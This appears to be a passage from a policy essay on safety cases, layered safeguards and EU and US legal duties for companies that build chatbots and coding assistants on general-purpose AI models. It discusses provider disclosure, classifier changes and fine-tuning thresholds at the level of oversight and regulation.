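McDermid and colleagues describe Google DeepMind's safety framework as including a safety case for keeping the number of incidents below a set level. They object that for harms this severe, even one incident seems highly undesirable. They suggest counting how often a safeguard has to act, since several safeguards would have to fail before anyone came to harm.

The shop could do something similar by recording how often the provider's classifier stops a dangerous request that the shop's own topic filter let through. A rise would be a warning that the filter was failing, even if nobody had yet received dangerous help. The count would not include requests that got past both layers.

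McDermid and colleagues also suggest that regulators hear both the developer's safety case and a *risk case* against it, presented by a team of testers. A furniture shop could hardly afford this, but one good risk case about a model would be useful to every maker of products built on that model.

Safety cases also have critics. Habli and colleagues recall that the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft showed how a safety case can become a paper exercise, and they concede that little robust evidence shows that regulating through safety cases works. A product maker that copied its provider's assurances into a file would have the paperwork without having checked any of the conditions those assurances depend on.

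### When the safeguards change but the model doesn't

Engineers have traditionally scrutinized a system most closely when deciding whether to put it into use. McDermid and colleagues note that general-purpose models change much faster than that approach allows for, so a safety case for them has to change too.

A new model is the obvious reason to review the shop's case again. A careful maker would keep its product on a fixed version of the model, repeat its comparison with the plain model when a new version comes out, and switch only after checking the results.

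However, staying on a fixed version is not enough. When Anthropic loosened Claude Fable 5's biology classifier in August, a product maker that had relied on the original block would have had an out-of-date safety case, even though neither its own code nor the model's weights had changed.

The coding assistant is even more exposed to this. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 depend partly on which flaws rival models can find, so a third company's release could change what the coding assistant will do. The assistant's maker would need to hear about changes to the safeguards as well as the model.

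### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on both model providers and product makers. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to document their models and give certain information to companies that build on them. The Act adds duties for models with *systemic risk*, and presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

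The Commission's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks among the risks that signatories must always assess. This makes providers responsible for the hazards in this dispute, an arrangement Ng opposed.

The product maker's duties depend mainly on what its product is for. Neither customer service nor help with programming is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The furniture shop must make sure customers know they are talking to an AI system, but the Act doesn't require it to check the underlying model for dangerous capabilities.

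A company that modifies a model can become a provider itself. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The company then takes on a provider's duties, but only for its modification. A company that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand conversations stays below this threshold, so it isn't subject to rules meant for large developers such as OpenAI.

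The line has little to do with danger, though. In the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, filtered models withstood up to 300 million tokens of further training on hazardous biology, after an original training run of 550 billion. Even twice as much further training would be

600 million / 550 billion ≈ 0.1%

of the original. Someone could therefore put dangerous knowledge back into a model with a few hundredths of a percent to a few tenths of a percent of its original training, and come nowhere near a third. Other laws may still apply to a person who does this on purpose, but the threshold would not catch a company that did it by accident.

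### State laws and federal guidance in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. Developers must normally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

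The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers help with biological weapons more fully than help with cyberattacks. It includes a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, if the result could be more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It includes cyberattacks only when a model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025 might not have qualified even if it had done enough damage, because people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Much of the hazard from a coding assistant is that it can help a human attacker, and that could fall outside the definition too.

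New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" (July 2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028. An audit could be particularly useful to product makers, who otherwise have to rely on the provider's own account of how well its safeguards work.

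All three laws apply to the developers of the largest models and place no duties on a furniture shop. Regulators in these states have therefore done the opposite of what Ng proposed, at least for catastrophic risks.

Federal guidance is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in January 2025. The draft advises developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure the risk, make sure they can manage it before release, and respond to misuse afterwards. NIST's *Generative AI Profile* (2024) is more relevant to the shop because it also covers organisations that use models they didn't train. It lists access to information about chemical and biological weapons among the risks of generative AI, and treats components from other companies as a separate risk. A shop that followed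 it would at least list virology as a hazard, but would still need the provider to tell it how serious that hazard was.

### What the provider need not tell

The AI Act comes closest to requiring this. Providers must give product makers enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limitations, and must keep that information up to date. But the minimum list, in Annex XII, mostly covers practical matters such as the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, accepted formats and the origin of its training data. Safety evaluation results and the description of attempted attacks appear instead in Annex XI, which lists what providers of systemic-risk models must prepare for regulators.

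There is a good reason for some of this secrecy. A detailed account of which attacks nearly worked would be as useful to an attacker as to a shop, and anyone can open an account and call themselves a product maker. Much of what the shop needs is less sensitive:

- whether the model exceeded the provider's danger threshold in biology or cybersecurity when tested without safeguards
- which safeguards apply by default to requests from other companies' products
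- which conditions the product maker has to meet for them to work
- notice when a model or its safeguards change in a way that affects these answers

Large providers already publish some of this in system cards and developer guides. California's law makes summaries of risk assessments public, and the European Code gives product makers a way to request further information. But none of these rules clearly requires a provider to warn a product maker before loosening a classifier.

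Product makers also need to pass information to the provider. The shop may be the first to notice a customer trying repeated jailbreaks, but it generally has no legal duty to tell the provider. The European Code calls for signatories to tell product makers how to report serious incidents, but a failed jailbreak is not a serious incident, and many shops would never look at the conversation.

McDermid and colleagues propose a similar exchange between regulators. A national AI regulator would deal with dangers that affect several industries and share its knowledge with the bodies that oversee shipping, medicine or cars. Those bodies would report back any problems that extend beyond their own field. This could work well for an AI system that plans ships' voyages, because a maritime authority already inspects ships. Furniture shops have no such regulator for their chatbots, so the provider's documentation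 may be the only warning they get.
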